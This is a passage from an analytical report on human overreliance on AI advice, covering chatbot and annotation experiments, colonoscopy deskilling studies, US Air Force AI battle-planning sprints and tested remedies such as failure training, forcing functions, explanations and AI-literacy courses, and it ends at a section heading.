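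The extra work therefore did not make people worse at the task overall. Most of the suggestions were wrong, so accepting more of them indiscriminately would have lowered accuracy. For accuracy to stay level or rise, the rate of false rejections must have fallen by more than the rate of missed errors rose. Perhaps some people looked up the right value and found it was the one they had been about to reject. The rise in missed errors still matters where a missed error is much worse than a false alarm, as when checking a list of targets.

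Participants missed errors more from lack of knowledge than from lack of effort. They caught 82% of the errors where the AI garbled a number and about 77% of those where it took a real number from the wrong year or category. They caught just 31% of the errors they could recognise only by applying the reporting rules, even though those rules were at the bottom of every screen.

Beck and colleagues also made the first three suggestions either all right or all wrong, which had no clear effect on how people treated the next seven. Participants weren't told when a suggestion was wrong, so those who missed the early errors had no reason to lose trust. That may be why the result seems to contradict Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it err.

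A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference either. Shaw and Nave's participants improved when they received both payment and feedback, so the feedback may have mattered more than the payment. But their payment of 20 cents for every right answer was also a more certain reward than a bonus that nine in ten people would not get.

In both experiments, people who thought well of AI were more likely to accept its mistakes. Shaw and Nave measured trust after the questions, so participants may partly have been describing what they had just done. Beck and colleagues' evidence is stronger here because 1,230 of their participants had completed a survey about AI at least a week before the task. Those with favourable views let more errors through and were less accurate.

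Four of the seven suggestions were wrong, so the task favoured people who leaned towards rejection. Rejecting every suggestion would score 57%, compared with 43% for accepting every one. The same sceptics might do worse than the enthusiasts with an AI that was right nine times out of ten. The experiment also had no group that worked without suggestions, so it cannot show whether the AI helped or harmed people overall.

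### People with AI against the better of the two

For an organisation deciding whether to keep a person in the process, the relevant comparison is between the person and AI together and whichever would do better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, made that comparison across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The losses came in tasks that involved making decisions, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, went better. The combination tended to beat both when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A person working with a better AI can do worse than the AI alone by rejecting too much of its good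 advice, as in the worked example of 100 decisions.

Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis predate the wide use of chatbots, so their average is a poor guide to current systems. Shaw and Nave's results allow the same comparison for a chatbot. On its own, the chatbot would have scored about 50% in every condition, because the researchers fixed its accuracy at that level.

| Condition | Person alone | Chatbot alone | Person with chatbot |
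|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 50% | 51% |
| Second, no time limit | 46.9% | 50% | 51.9% |
| Second, 30 seconds | 32.6% | 50% | 38.9% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 50% | 49.6% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 50% | 63.3% |

People using the chatbot did not clearly outperform both people alone and the chatbot alone in any condition, though they could have done much better. The chatbot was right or wrong at random, so its errors were independent of people's own. Someone who always chose correctly between their own answer and the chatbot's would have scored 73% in the first experiment and 82% in the last condition. People with payment and feedback did about as well without the chatbot as with it, because the harm from its wrong answers cancelled the benefit of its right ones.

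These puzzles are weak evidence about open-ended work such as writing a plan. The managers in *Beyond Black Boxes* wrote better plans with GPT-4o than without it, in line with the meta-analysis's finding on creative tasks. But nobody graded plans that GPT-4o had written by itself, so it is unclear whether the managers' plans were better than the AI's own.

### Lower effort, less learning and lost skill

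People who do badly with an AI may be making less effort while using it. They may also be learning less than they would by doing the task themselves, or losing a skill they already had. Researchers can study effort while the tool is in use, but only a test without the tool can reveal poorer learning or lost skill. To show that a loss lasts, they must test people some time after the tool is removed.

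The chatbot and annotation experiments mainly recorded answers people gave while the AI was available, so they are at most evidence about effort. Shaw and Nave's second experiment includes a small test of unaided reasoning, because one question came without a chatbot. With no time limit, participants got it right 46.9% of the time, about the same as the 45.8% for people in the first experiment who never had a chatbot. A few minutes with the chatbot evidently did little damage to their reasoning, though nobody would expect a skill to disappear that quickly.

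Motivation may decline before ability does. Beck and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which working with AI improved people's immediate performance but left them less motivated and more bored when they returned to working alone. People may therefore do worse without AI because they are bored, even if they have lost no ability.

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could turn into cancer. Software can mark suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a type of precancerous growth. A higher rate is associated with better cancer prevention.

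Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors, each with more than 2,000 colonoscopies behind them, at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for the procedure at the end of 2021. The software was then on for some days and off for others, and the researchers looked only at examinations done without it. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the software was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

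The study was observational, and every centre adopted the software at about the same time, so there was no comparison group of doctors without it. Patients examined later were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of lost skill. It notes that a general trend over time, a different mix of cases or the season could still explain the fall. Budzyń and Romańczyk, in comments published by The Hospitalist, reply that the fall appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors, which they take as a sign of "a genuine change in behavior".

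The change in the doctors' behaviour does not necessarily mean they lost skill. They were still using the software on other days, so they may have searched less carefully when it was off because they had got used to its help. The study ended after three months and did not follow them after the software was permanently removed. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination stayed almost exactly the same, although these were too rare for a precise comparison.

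Published replies to the study include a letter from Levartovsky and Kopylov. A Norwegian trial has since tested what happens after doctors stop using the software. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the earlier study. Each doctor worked first without the software, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers measured how often doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

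| Doctors | Before | With the software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors showed no significant change at any stage, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest loss of skill. Given its margin of error, their final rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 31%, which just excludes a fall as large as the one in Poland.

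The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the software. Pedersen and colleagues had expected this gain to last, which would have meant that the software had taught the doctors something. Without the software, their final rate was 36.3%, which was higher than at the start, but the difference practically disappeared after adjustment for changes in their patients. The software had no detectable effect on what the doctors could do without it.

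Even this is uncertain evidence about learning. These doctors were still gaining experience, and on average more than a year passed between their first and last stages. They might have improved without the software, so a flat result could hide some harm from it. Ruling this out would require a comparison with trainees who never used the software, which the trial lacked. The last stage also provided little data on three of the seven doctors, who each performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies.

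The Polish and Norwegian results could both be right. The Norwegian measure leaves out polyps under 5 millimetres, and the Polish doctors, who found fewer adenomas but as many advanced ones, may have been missing mainly small growths. The Polish doctors also kept switching between days with and without the software, while the Norwegians stopped using it altogether and had at least several weeks to return to their old habits. If the switching explains the difference, the Polish study measured a lapse in attention that goes away when people have to rely on themselves again. Researchers could check this by tracking whether the detection rate of doctors like those in Poland recovers after the software is withdrawn.

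## Military planning staffs and AI-generated courses of action

Commanders usually choose between plans that a staff has prepared, so software can influence their decisions without advising them directly. In 2025 the US Air Force tested software that writes such plans and reported that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48% of the human planners' plans. The tests are good evidence that software can quickly produce workable plans from well-prepared data, but they did not measure whether commanders who receive those plans make better choices.

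### How a staff prepares a choice

To plan an operation, a headquarters forms a temporary team of officers from operations, intelligence, logistics, communications and other fields. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes the team's work as analysing the mission, developing courses of action, comparing them and making a recommendation. Staffs also wargame their plans, playing each one through, turn by turn, against the enemy's likely reactions. The commander sees only the options that survive this process, and relies on the staff to have checked the facts behind them.

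AI can now be used at every step of planning. Chapa and Cantu, a teacher and a graduate of the US Marine Corps Command and Staff College, describe exercises there in 2024 and 2025 in which some students could use a language model. The students used it mostly for mission analysis, when a team is still gathering ideas, and less for the later steps. They also used it more outside their own specialty. An artillery officer was keener to consult it when he had to play a logistics planner, because he expected it to be more reliable on the basics of an unfamiliar field than on the finer points of his own. That expectation is reasonable, but it led him to rely on the model more in a field where he was less able to spot its mistakes.

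The US Army is testing COA-GPT, a program that drafts plans and should cut planning time from days or hours to seconds. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration* (2026) describes a trial in California in July 2026 but gives no results. At the Army's staff college, 32 students played nine full turns of an AI-enabled wargame in a day, a five-fold increase according to the U.S. Army's *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*. An article in War on the Rocks describes a system already in service, the Pentagon's Agent Network, which launched in June 2026 and scans intelligence and turns it into options for commanders within seconds.

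### The sprints at Nellis

The best-documented tests are the Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. A unit based at Nellis Air Force Base hosts them in Las Vegas. Over two weeks, software teams build tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The first three sprints each covered one step of the work, and a fourth event, MASH, combined the three steps.

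| Event | Task | People without the new tools | With the new tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | List possible actions against an aircraft, ship or other object | Baseline | Decisions seven times faster, three times as many valid answers |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose weapons for a target | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Write full courses of action | About 19 minutes, 48% viable | Under a minute, 97% viable for the best tool |
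| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | 50 to 60 minutes per task, by one officer's estimate | Five or six tasks in the same time |

Deb Henley, an Air Force public affairs writer, reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming* (2025) that battle managers in the first sprint worked through one scenario with their existing tools, then a similar one with the new software. So part of the improvement could have come from practice. The software and the humans had about the same error rate.

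Officials described the second sprint differently. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reported that the software was as accurate as people, and that one adjustment would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude told reporters that not all of the AI's plans were viable and that the errors were subtle. He gave the example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon under cloudy skies. Both accounts may be accurate, since human planners working at speed also make many mistakes.

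### What 97% and 48% compare

The third sprint had six industry teams and one military team, working with American, Canadian and British operators. In the Air Force's own account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who led the programme, on the software's "viability and tactical validity". War on the Rocks explains the term as whether a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the available forces. Henley does not say who judged the software, by what standard or on how many plans, and it is unclear whether the judges knew which plans came from software.

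The 97% is the best tool's score, while the 48% is typical human performance. Picking the highest of several scores tends to overstate how good that tool is, even if all the tools are equally good. If all seven teams' tools were right 85% of the time and judges scored 20 plans from each, there would be about a three in four chance that at least one tool scored 95% or more. Chance may have affected the real figures less than this, but nobody outside the programme can tell without the number of plans and the other tools' scores.

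The data also suited the software. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that people and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, with spreadsheets on missiles, jammers and other equipment (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026). The company behind the best tool had put all the data into a consistent format and translated the written passages for its software. The human planners had to remember the material under deliberate pressure, with an hour to solve problems outside their normal training. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. In a real crisis, there might not be time to prepare the data so well, and the planners might know their equipment better.

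The improvement between the second and third sprints is hard to interpret because the tasks changed. The best tool's high score also doesn't show that developers had fixed mistakes like the one with the infrared weapon. The simulations in the series did not fully include weather, and staff in the third sprint added effects such as closed airfields by hand, so the tools may have had little chance to repeat that mistake.

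The published comparison tests software alone against people alone, but the Air Force intends people to use the software. Henley gives no viability rate for plans that people made with the software's help. That rate could be higher than 97% if planners caught the remaining faults, or lower if they spoiled good plans. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the AI's plans as "80% solutions" that she could build on. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action was one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

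These were also short tactical problems, such as protecting a drifting ship or moving aircraft from a damaged base. They provide little evidence about a headquarters that plans a campaign over days or weeks, where the staff must first decide what problem it is trying to solve.

### The options a commander never sees

In the second Air Force DASH sprint, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), the tools ranked their solutions by the commander's intent and the changing situation, and often gave reasons. A battle manager who divided the hour equally among the problems would have three minutes for each, or 0.6 seconds per solution. People can't review options that quickly, so the ranking determines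 which ones they consider, and a good option in 150th place is unlikely to reach the commander.

Linking tools in sequence can remove options even earlier. At MASH, the first tool recommended actions against a target, the second ranked the forces suited to each action, and the third built courses of action from that ranking (Henley, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, 2026). If the first tool leaves out jamming an enemy radar, the later tools never propose a jammer. The final plans could all be viable, and the commander would have no sign that an option was missing. In July, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was still under way (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

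Human staffs leave out good options too, and software can help with that. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. The second sprint made him consider space, naval and cyber forces. But he said he lacked the training to make full use of them, so he might struggle to judge a plan that depended on them or to explain it to a commander.

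Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's battle-network programmes, prefers to start with narrow uses of AI. He argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that operators then still have a good sense of what the results should look like and can check them. The third sprint instead gave people unfamiliar problems that involved several services. Software may offer the most new ideas on such problems, but its users are also least able to check those ideas.

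### Three plans and one bridge

Suppose that a brigade must take a town across a river. The military's database lists the only nearby bridge as strong enough for tanks, but a flood has since weakened it. The software offers three courses of action:

| Plan | Main advantage | Needs the bridge to carry tanks |
|---|---|---|
| Cross with the whole force at night | Surprise | Yes |
| Shell the far bank, then cross at dawn | Fewer losses | Yes |
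| Send infantry by boat, then bring the tanks over | Less risk of an ambush | Yes |

All three plans depend on the same assumption, so they fail together if it is false, even though the commander seems to have a real choice between surprise, safety and caution. If that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, all three plans fail together in one case out of ten. If each plan depended on an independent assumption with the same 10% chance of being false, they would all fail together in only one case out of a thousand.

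A judge who used the same database would rate every plan viable. The score measures whether the plans fit the data, so it can't reveal a fault in the data. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) warns planners more generally against relying too much on quantitative measures.

A human staff could make the same mistake, as the outdated record of the school at Minab shows. But an officer planning the crossing may ask an engineer about the bridge, while one reviewing three finished plans will probably spend the time comparing them. War on the Rocks similarly argues that more coherent AI output may hide a weak assumption behind persuasive reasoning. The commander could expose the problem by asking why no plan uses the ford upstream. Officers who had considered the ford could answer, but those who had only received the three plans might not know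 whether the software had rejected it or never considered it.

The published DASH results do not show how often planners notice a false premise, and rating the finished plans is not enough to measure this. The organisers could put a false premise in the briefing and compare planners who draft their own options with planners who receive the software's.

### West Point cadets and a go/no-go decision

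A small exercise with West Point cadets came closer to testing judgement but produced no usable measurements. Randall Hill describes it in the essay *How Our West Point Cadets Used Experimental AI* (2024). He directs the University of Southern California institute that built the software the cadets used, a language model trained on Army doctrine and ethics.

In a fictional war against a strong enemy, cadets had to advise an artillery battalion commander on whether to go ahead with an urgent mission. After several hours of instruction, they could consult the AI about tactics, the situation and the law, but were not supposed to ask it what to do. This rule left the recommendation to the cadets, although the AI's selection of facts could still influence it.

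Hill was glad that the cadets checked the AI's responses against their own studies. He doesn't report how many cadets took part, what they decided, or how cadets without the AI would have done. The essay shows that such an exercise is practical, but not whether the AI improved the cadets' advice.

### Smaller staffs or spare expertise

If software can draft plans in seconds, a headquarters may need fewer people. The War on the Rocks article argues for cutting mainly those who collect data and assemble briefings, and keeping those with the experience to challenge the results. A smaller headquarters is easier to move and hide, and emits fewer radio signals that an enemy can detect. It also has fewer specialist sections whose work it must reconcile.

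The same article gives the main reasons to keep spare people on a staff. They help it survive a severed network link or the loss of a section chief. If an enemy misleads the software with decoys and false signals, a thin staff may just process the false information faster. Officers who always plan with software may also lose the ability to plan without it. Canter (2026), in *Automating the Action Officer*, similarly thinks too much automation in Pentagon offices would weaken critical thinking and break the chain of human accountability.

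Much depends on whether a few experts can replace many ordinary officers. Suppose that each of five officers has a 20% chance of noticing the weak bridge, independently of the others. The chance that at least one notices is 67%. Two experts with a 45% chance each do slightly better, at 70%. But if each staff loses one person, the larger one still has a 59% chance and the smaller one only 45%. The smaller staff is as good on an ordinary day and worse after a casualty. (If everyone reads the same AI summary, their chances are no longer independent, and extra people add less.)

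In the earlier Marine exercises, small teams often gave students jobs outside their specialty, and those students had more reason to consult the AI. In the last and largest exercise, many students worked in their own field and found its answers redundant, though the novelty may also have worn off by then. If staff cuts force officers to cover unfamiliar fields, a smaller staff could end up relying on AI most in the fields where nobody can check its answers.

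War on the Rocks proposes testing the idea in one headquarters. A fair trial would compare staffs of different sizes on the same problems, with the network working and then cut off, and with some false information in the data. If the trial measured only planning speed, the smallest staff with the fastest software would probably score best.

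## Training methods and interface changes tested against overreliance

The best-supported remedies for overreliance are letting trainees experience an aid's failures and making people think before they see its advice. Explanations of the advice have mostly helped less than researchers hoped, and the main trial of doctors with AI training could not show whether the training helped. Many of the experiments count only how often people accept wrong advice, so a remedy can look successful even if it also makes people reject good advice.

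### What a remedy can cost

Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students steered a simulated aircraft while monitoring its gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always accurate.

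| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Aid right (88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent (6) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid wrong (6) | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All (100) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The figures for the 12 events on which the aid failed follow approximately from the reported errors and totals.)

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce (omission errors), compared with 3% for students without it. Those with the aid also followed its wrong instructions 65% of the time (commission errors). They still did better overall, because the aid helped them with the other 88 events. Making them ignore the aid would have prevented nearly all errors of both kinds but lowered their average score by five points.

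The same thing can happen in the worked example of 100 decisions, where the person alone is right in 70 and the advice is right in 80. The next table compares two imaginary remedies. Its first two columns of figures cover only the cases of disagreement.

| | Accepts wrong advice | Accepts right advice | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 20% | 50% | 79.2 |
| More reluctance to switch | 10% | 33% | 76.5 |
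| Better detection of wrong advice | 10% | 50% | 80.6 |

Both remedies halve the overreliance rate, so they would look equally effective in a study that measured only that rate. But the first doesn't improve the person's ability to tell good advice from bad (d′ stays at 0.84), and it leads to nearly three fewer right decisions.

Advice in laboratory experiments is often wrong half the time, as it was at West Point, and this makes the first remedy look better than it is. If the advice in the example were right in only 50 cases, the extra reluctance to follow it would raise the number of right decisions from 70.5 to 71.5. The same training could therefore improve decisions in an experiment but worsen them at work.

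### Practice with an aid that fails

People tend to stop checking an aid that never seems to fail, so a trainer can let them see it fail while nothing is at stake. An experiment published in 2008 tested this with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process using an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended responses. The researchers let some of them experience rare failures of the aid during training. They then measured how much information each person looked up to verify the aid's recommendations, which is more direct than inferring checking from people's answers.

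Experiencing failures significantly increased checking, although the researchers cautioned that it might not prevent complacency completely. Commission errors were associated with low levels of checking, but not everyone who checked too little made one.

People may learn quite specific lessons from failures. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested an aid that both raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Some of their 24 participants experienced missed alarms in training, while the others were only told that failures might occur. Those who had experienced missed alarms relied less on the alarms and made fewer omission errors, but they did not check the diagnoses more or make fewer commission errors than the others. Similarly, an analyst who has seen software miss a target may be no better prepared for software that identifies the wrong one.

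Warnings seem to have less effect than experience. Skitka's students estimated their aid's reliability at about 82%, below the actual 94%, but still followed most of its wrong instructions. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The 2008 result is compatible with this if "prevented" means eliminated, because the training reduced the problem without removing it.

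Warnings can help, however. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experiments, including one by Kupfer and colleagues in which 93 people selected job candidates with an AI dashboard. Participants who had learned about possible errors in the system checked its recommendations more thoroughly, and thorough checking was associated with more accurate decisions.

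Seeing failures can also make people too sceptical. In an experiment by Nourani and colleagues, which the same review describes, people who first saw a system's weaknesses made fewer errors than those who first saw its strengths, but they relied on it less and underestimated what it could do. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey likewise found that failures had stronger effects than good experiences. Training that shows mostly failures could therefore produce the aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues observed. Nourani and colleagues recommend showing trainees both correct and wrong outputs.

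Trainees also have to find out that the aid was wrong. The crowdworkers in Beck and colleagues' study never found out, and they were no more careful after the aid made a run of early errors.

The main drawback of this remedy is the time needed for training and for the extra checks at work. Checking advice need not lead people to reject it when it is correct. The size of the benefit is very uncertain because each experiment had only 24 participants.

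### Accountability for accuracy

People who expect to justify their decisions may examine the evidence more carefully. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that participants made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Wilkins cites that experiment in a thesis on accountability and automation as evidence that accountability can improve performance. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes an earlier series of studies with two groups of people and links the benefit to participants who felt accountable.

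Results with professionals are less encouraging. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried to make pilots feel accountable during simulated flights in computerised cockpits, but this did not significantly affect their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more. The researchers made this comparison afterwards, so it may only show that conscientious pilots feel accountable and also check their instruments.

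In Kupfer and colleagues' experiment, stressing people's responsibility did not significantly increase checking either. Romeo and Conti conclude that accountability lacks empirical support as a remedy. Their conclusion is too strong, because their review covers only studies published since 2015 and omits the favourable experiments of 1996 and 2000. A fairer conclusion is that accountability sometimes helps, but telling professionals they are responsible adds little when they already know it.

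Military officers are probably more likely to look at the evidence if they must justify each decision than if they must explain a backlog, which gives them a reason to skip it. Payment and feedback helped Shaw and Nave's participants, but officers rarely get such prompt feedback on military decisions.

### A first answer or a pause

Software can also withhold its advice until the person has had a chance to think. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions. The best-known test, by Buçinca and colleagues in 2021, had 199 participants choose substitute ingredients in a nutrition task. According to Romeo and Conti, it compared six conditions:

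- Three forcing functions, in which the advice appeared only on request, only after a first answer, or only after a wait.
- Two ordinary displays, which gave the advice with an explanation or with a statement of its uncertainty.
- No AI.

When the AI was wrong, people relied on it significantly less with the forcing functions than with the ordinary displays. When it was right, people performed similarly with both.

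Participants trusted and preferred the ordinary displays, which took less mental effort, even though they performed worse with them. An organisation that chose its software by user satisfaction might well choose the less effective version. The forcing functions also worked better for people who enjoy demanding mental tasks, and these people may need the help least.

Having people answer before they see the AI's advice may reduce the benefit they get from an accurate system, even though it protects them better against an inaccurate one. Cabitza and colleagues tested doctors who read heart traces and scans either before or after seeing the AI's diagnosis. Seeing it first improved the doctors' accuracy but also increased the influence of wrong diagnoses. When the doctors answered first, some stuck too closely to their own view, even when it was wrong, while others became complacent after the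 AI had agreed with them. Agudo and colleagues found that people judging a defendant's guilt were more likely to agree with a wrong AI assessment if they saw it before forming their own.

Requiring people to answer before they see the AI's advice also leaves a lot of overreliance. The West Point experiment and most others that used the judge-advisor sequence already had this requirement, and participants still switched to wrong answers.

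A pause of 30 seconds before each of 1,000 recommendations would add more than eight hours to a reviewer's work, but it may be worth it if people use the time to look at the evidence. Cao and colleagues, whom Romeo and Conti also cite, found that giving people more time to examine a problem before the AI's advice appeared encouraged them to trust their own judgement, while giving them less time to decide afterwards made the advice more influential. The effect was weaker in a spatial reasoning task than in one that involved estimating a count.

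### Explanations

An explanation should let people see whether an AI tool's recommendation rests on good reasons, but people can also take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the tool is competent.

*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) studied explanations in medical triage, the task of deciding which casualty to treat first. The 263 participants were civilians with no medical training. The research was part of a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

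1. The participant chose between two casualties.
2. The participant then saw an AI's decision in a similar case with different details. The AI made either the equivalent choice or the opposite one.
3. An explanation appeared by default, appeared only if the participant pressed a button, or was not available.
4. The participant rated their trust in the AI on a five-point scale.

Agreement with the AI mattered more to participants' trust than explanations did. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the AI had made the same choice as the participant. Showing explanations by default rather than behind a button made almost no difference (0.94 times the odds). Trust was lower when there was no explanation (0.64 times the odds), but this result was not statistically significant.

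Smith and colleagues' data do not show whether explanations affected trust more among people who already agreed with the AI or among those who disagreed, because the difference between the groups was far from significant. Removing the explanation multiplied the odds of higher trust by 0.64 among participants who disagreed and by about 0.90 (0.64 × 1.41) among those who agreed. The estimated effect was therefore smaller among those who agreed, although Smith and colleagues say it was larger.

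The experiment also can't show whether explanations reduce overreliance, because the triage cases had no agreed right answer and participants rated the AI without having to decide whether to follow it.

Experiments with right answers have mostly been discouraging. The following examples come from Romeo and Conti's review:

- Cecil and colleagues found that explanations did not protect 1,403 people from wrong advice in a personnel selection task. Complex explanations added to their mental workload.
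- Naiseh and colleagues gave 41 people four kinds of explanation for an AI's checks on chemotherapy prescriptions. None significantly improved their ability to detect wrong recommendations.
- Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues studied 92 radiologists, some of whom saw maps marking the areas behind the AI's assessment of a mammogram. The maps helped when the AI was right and encouraged overdiagnosis when it was wrong, probably because radiologists concentrated on the marked areas.

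Vasconcelos and colleagues found explanations more useful in experiments with 731 people solving mazes. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, so an explanation reduces overreliance when it makes a hard task easier to check. For example, a route drawn on a maze is easier to check than a paragraph about how the software found it. Source data may have reduced the Israeli soldiers' aversion to AI for a similar reason.

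Cabitza and colleagues propose leaving out the AI's answer. In a study with 16 orthopaedic specialists, the software showed similar past X-rays instead of a diagnosis, which encouraged the doctors to compare cases. This design gives doctors no recommendation to defer to, but it also deprives them of correct recommendations.

### Structured challenge

Another approach is to make people argue against a recommendation before they accept it. A recent doctoral dissertation on military cyber-intelligence reports a very large benefit. It compared 156 participants in four groups:

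| Group | What participants had |
|---|---|
| Adversarial questioning | Questions that challenged the recommendation |
| Alternative scenarios | A task of generating other possible accounts |
| Probability aids | Help with reasoning about probabilities |
| Control | None of these |

Adversarial questioning did best, raising decision accuracy by 13 percentage points over the control group, and the effect was greater when the intelligence was ambiguous. The gain equals 1.3 standard deviations, so if scores followed a normal curve, the average person in the adversarial questioning group would have outperformed about 90% of the control group.

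An effect this large from a simple intervention calls for caution. The main statistics are consistent with each other, but the paper is on Zenodo, an open repository that does not review uploads. The abstract does not report whether the participants were serving analysts or how often the AI was wrong. If the AI was usually wrong, any habit of rejecting its output would have raised accuracy.

The dissertation also reports a surprisingly large benefit from combining analysts with AI. In 50 simulated attacks, analysts working with AI had an average detection score of 0.71, compared with 0.46 for analysts alone and 0.39 for AI alone. If these scores are detection rates and the analysts and the AI had worked independently, counting every attack that either detected would give only about 0.67. The analysts and the AI may have helped each other, but in Vaccaro and colleagues' review, such pairs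 usually did worse than the better partner alone. The dissertation's results justify testing adversarial questioning again, but they are a poor basis for predicting how much it would help a military staff.

Jovchevski and colleagues propose building the challenge into the software, with "reflection machines" that prompt users to think about their decisions and "defeaters" that give them reasons to doubt a recommendation. They argue on philosophical grounds that both tools could encourage critical trust. The dissertation's result is consistent with their idea. But a tool that produces objections to every recommendation, good or bad, can improve decisions only if its objections are stronger when the advice is wrong.

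### AI-literacy teaching

AI literacy courses teach what AI can do, how to use it and where it goes wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the trial that seems most relevant, which took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate the models' output critically.

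The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult diagnoses from ChatGPT. Half of them received its unaltered answers. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the answers for three cases. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The doctors who received the errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

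In the trial, wrong advice still misled doctors who had taken a 20-hour course. The trial had no group of untrained doctors, who might have lost 14 points or 30, so it doesn't show that the course failed. *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), the trial's registration, states that every doctor would complete the training before taking part. There was also no group without ChatGPT, so the trial can't establish whether doctors would have done better with no AI than with the flawed version.

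A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested an interface change meant to reduce overreliance. Its 72 doctors, who also had AI training, again judged six cases, with errors in three of ChatGPT's answers. Half of them saw ChatGPT's score on a standard test and, beside each answer, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

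Unlike a general warning, the traffic light shows doctors which answers to doubt, so it could help them accept fewer wrong answers without becoming suspicious of everything. The trial's overall score is consistent with this, but it combines cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong. The doctors also saw the test score and the traffic light together, so either could have produced the gain.

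The traffic light is itself an automated aid, and doctors may come to rely on it too much. It probably worked well here because the researchers had inserted the errors by hand, and three other models could recognise them. In ordinary use, several language models may make the same mistake, and then a wrong answer would get a green light.

Romeo and Conti conclude that higher AI literacy leads to better-calibrated reliance, based mainly on Horowitz and Kahn's survey and an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues. The survey measured what people already knew, and Kupfer and colleagues told participants about possible errors, so neither study tested a course. The West Point study didn't test one either, although the cadets had a lower error rate.

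### Students, doctors and soldiers

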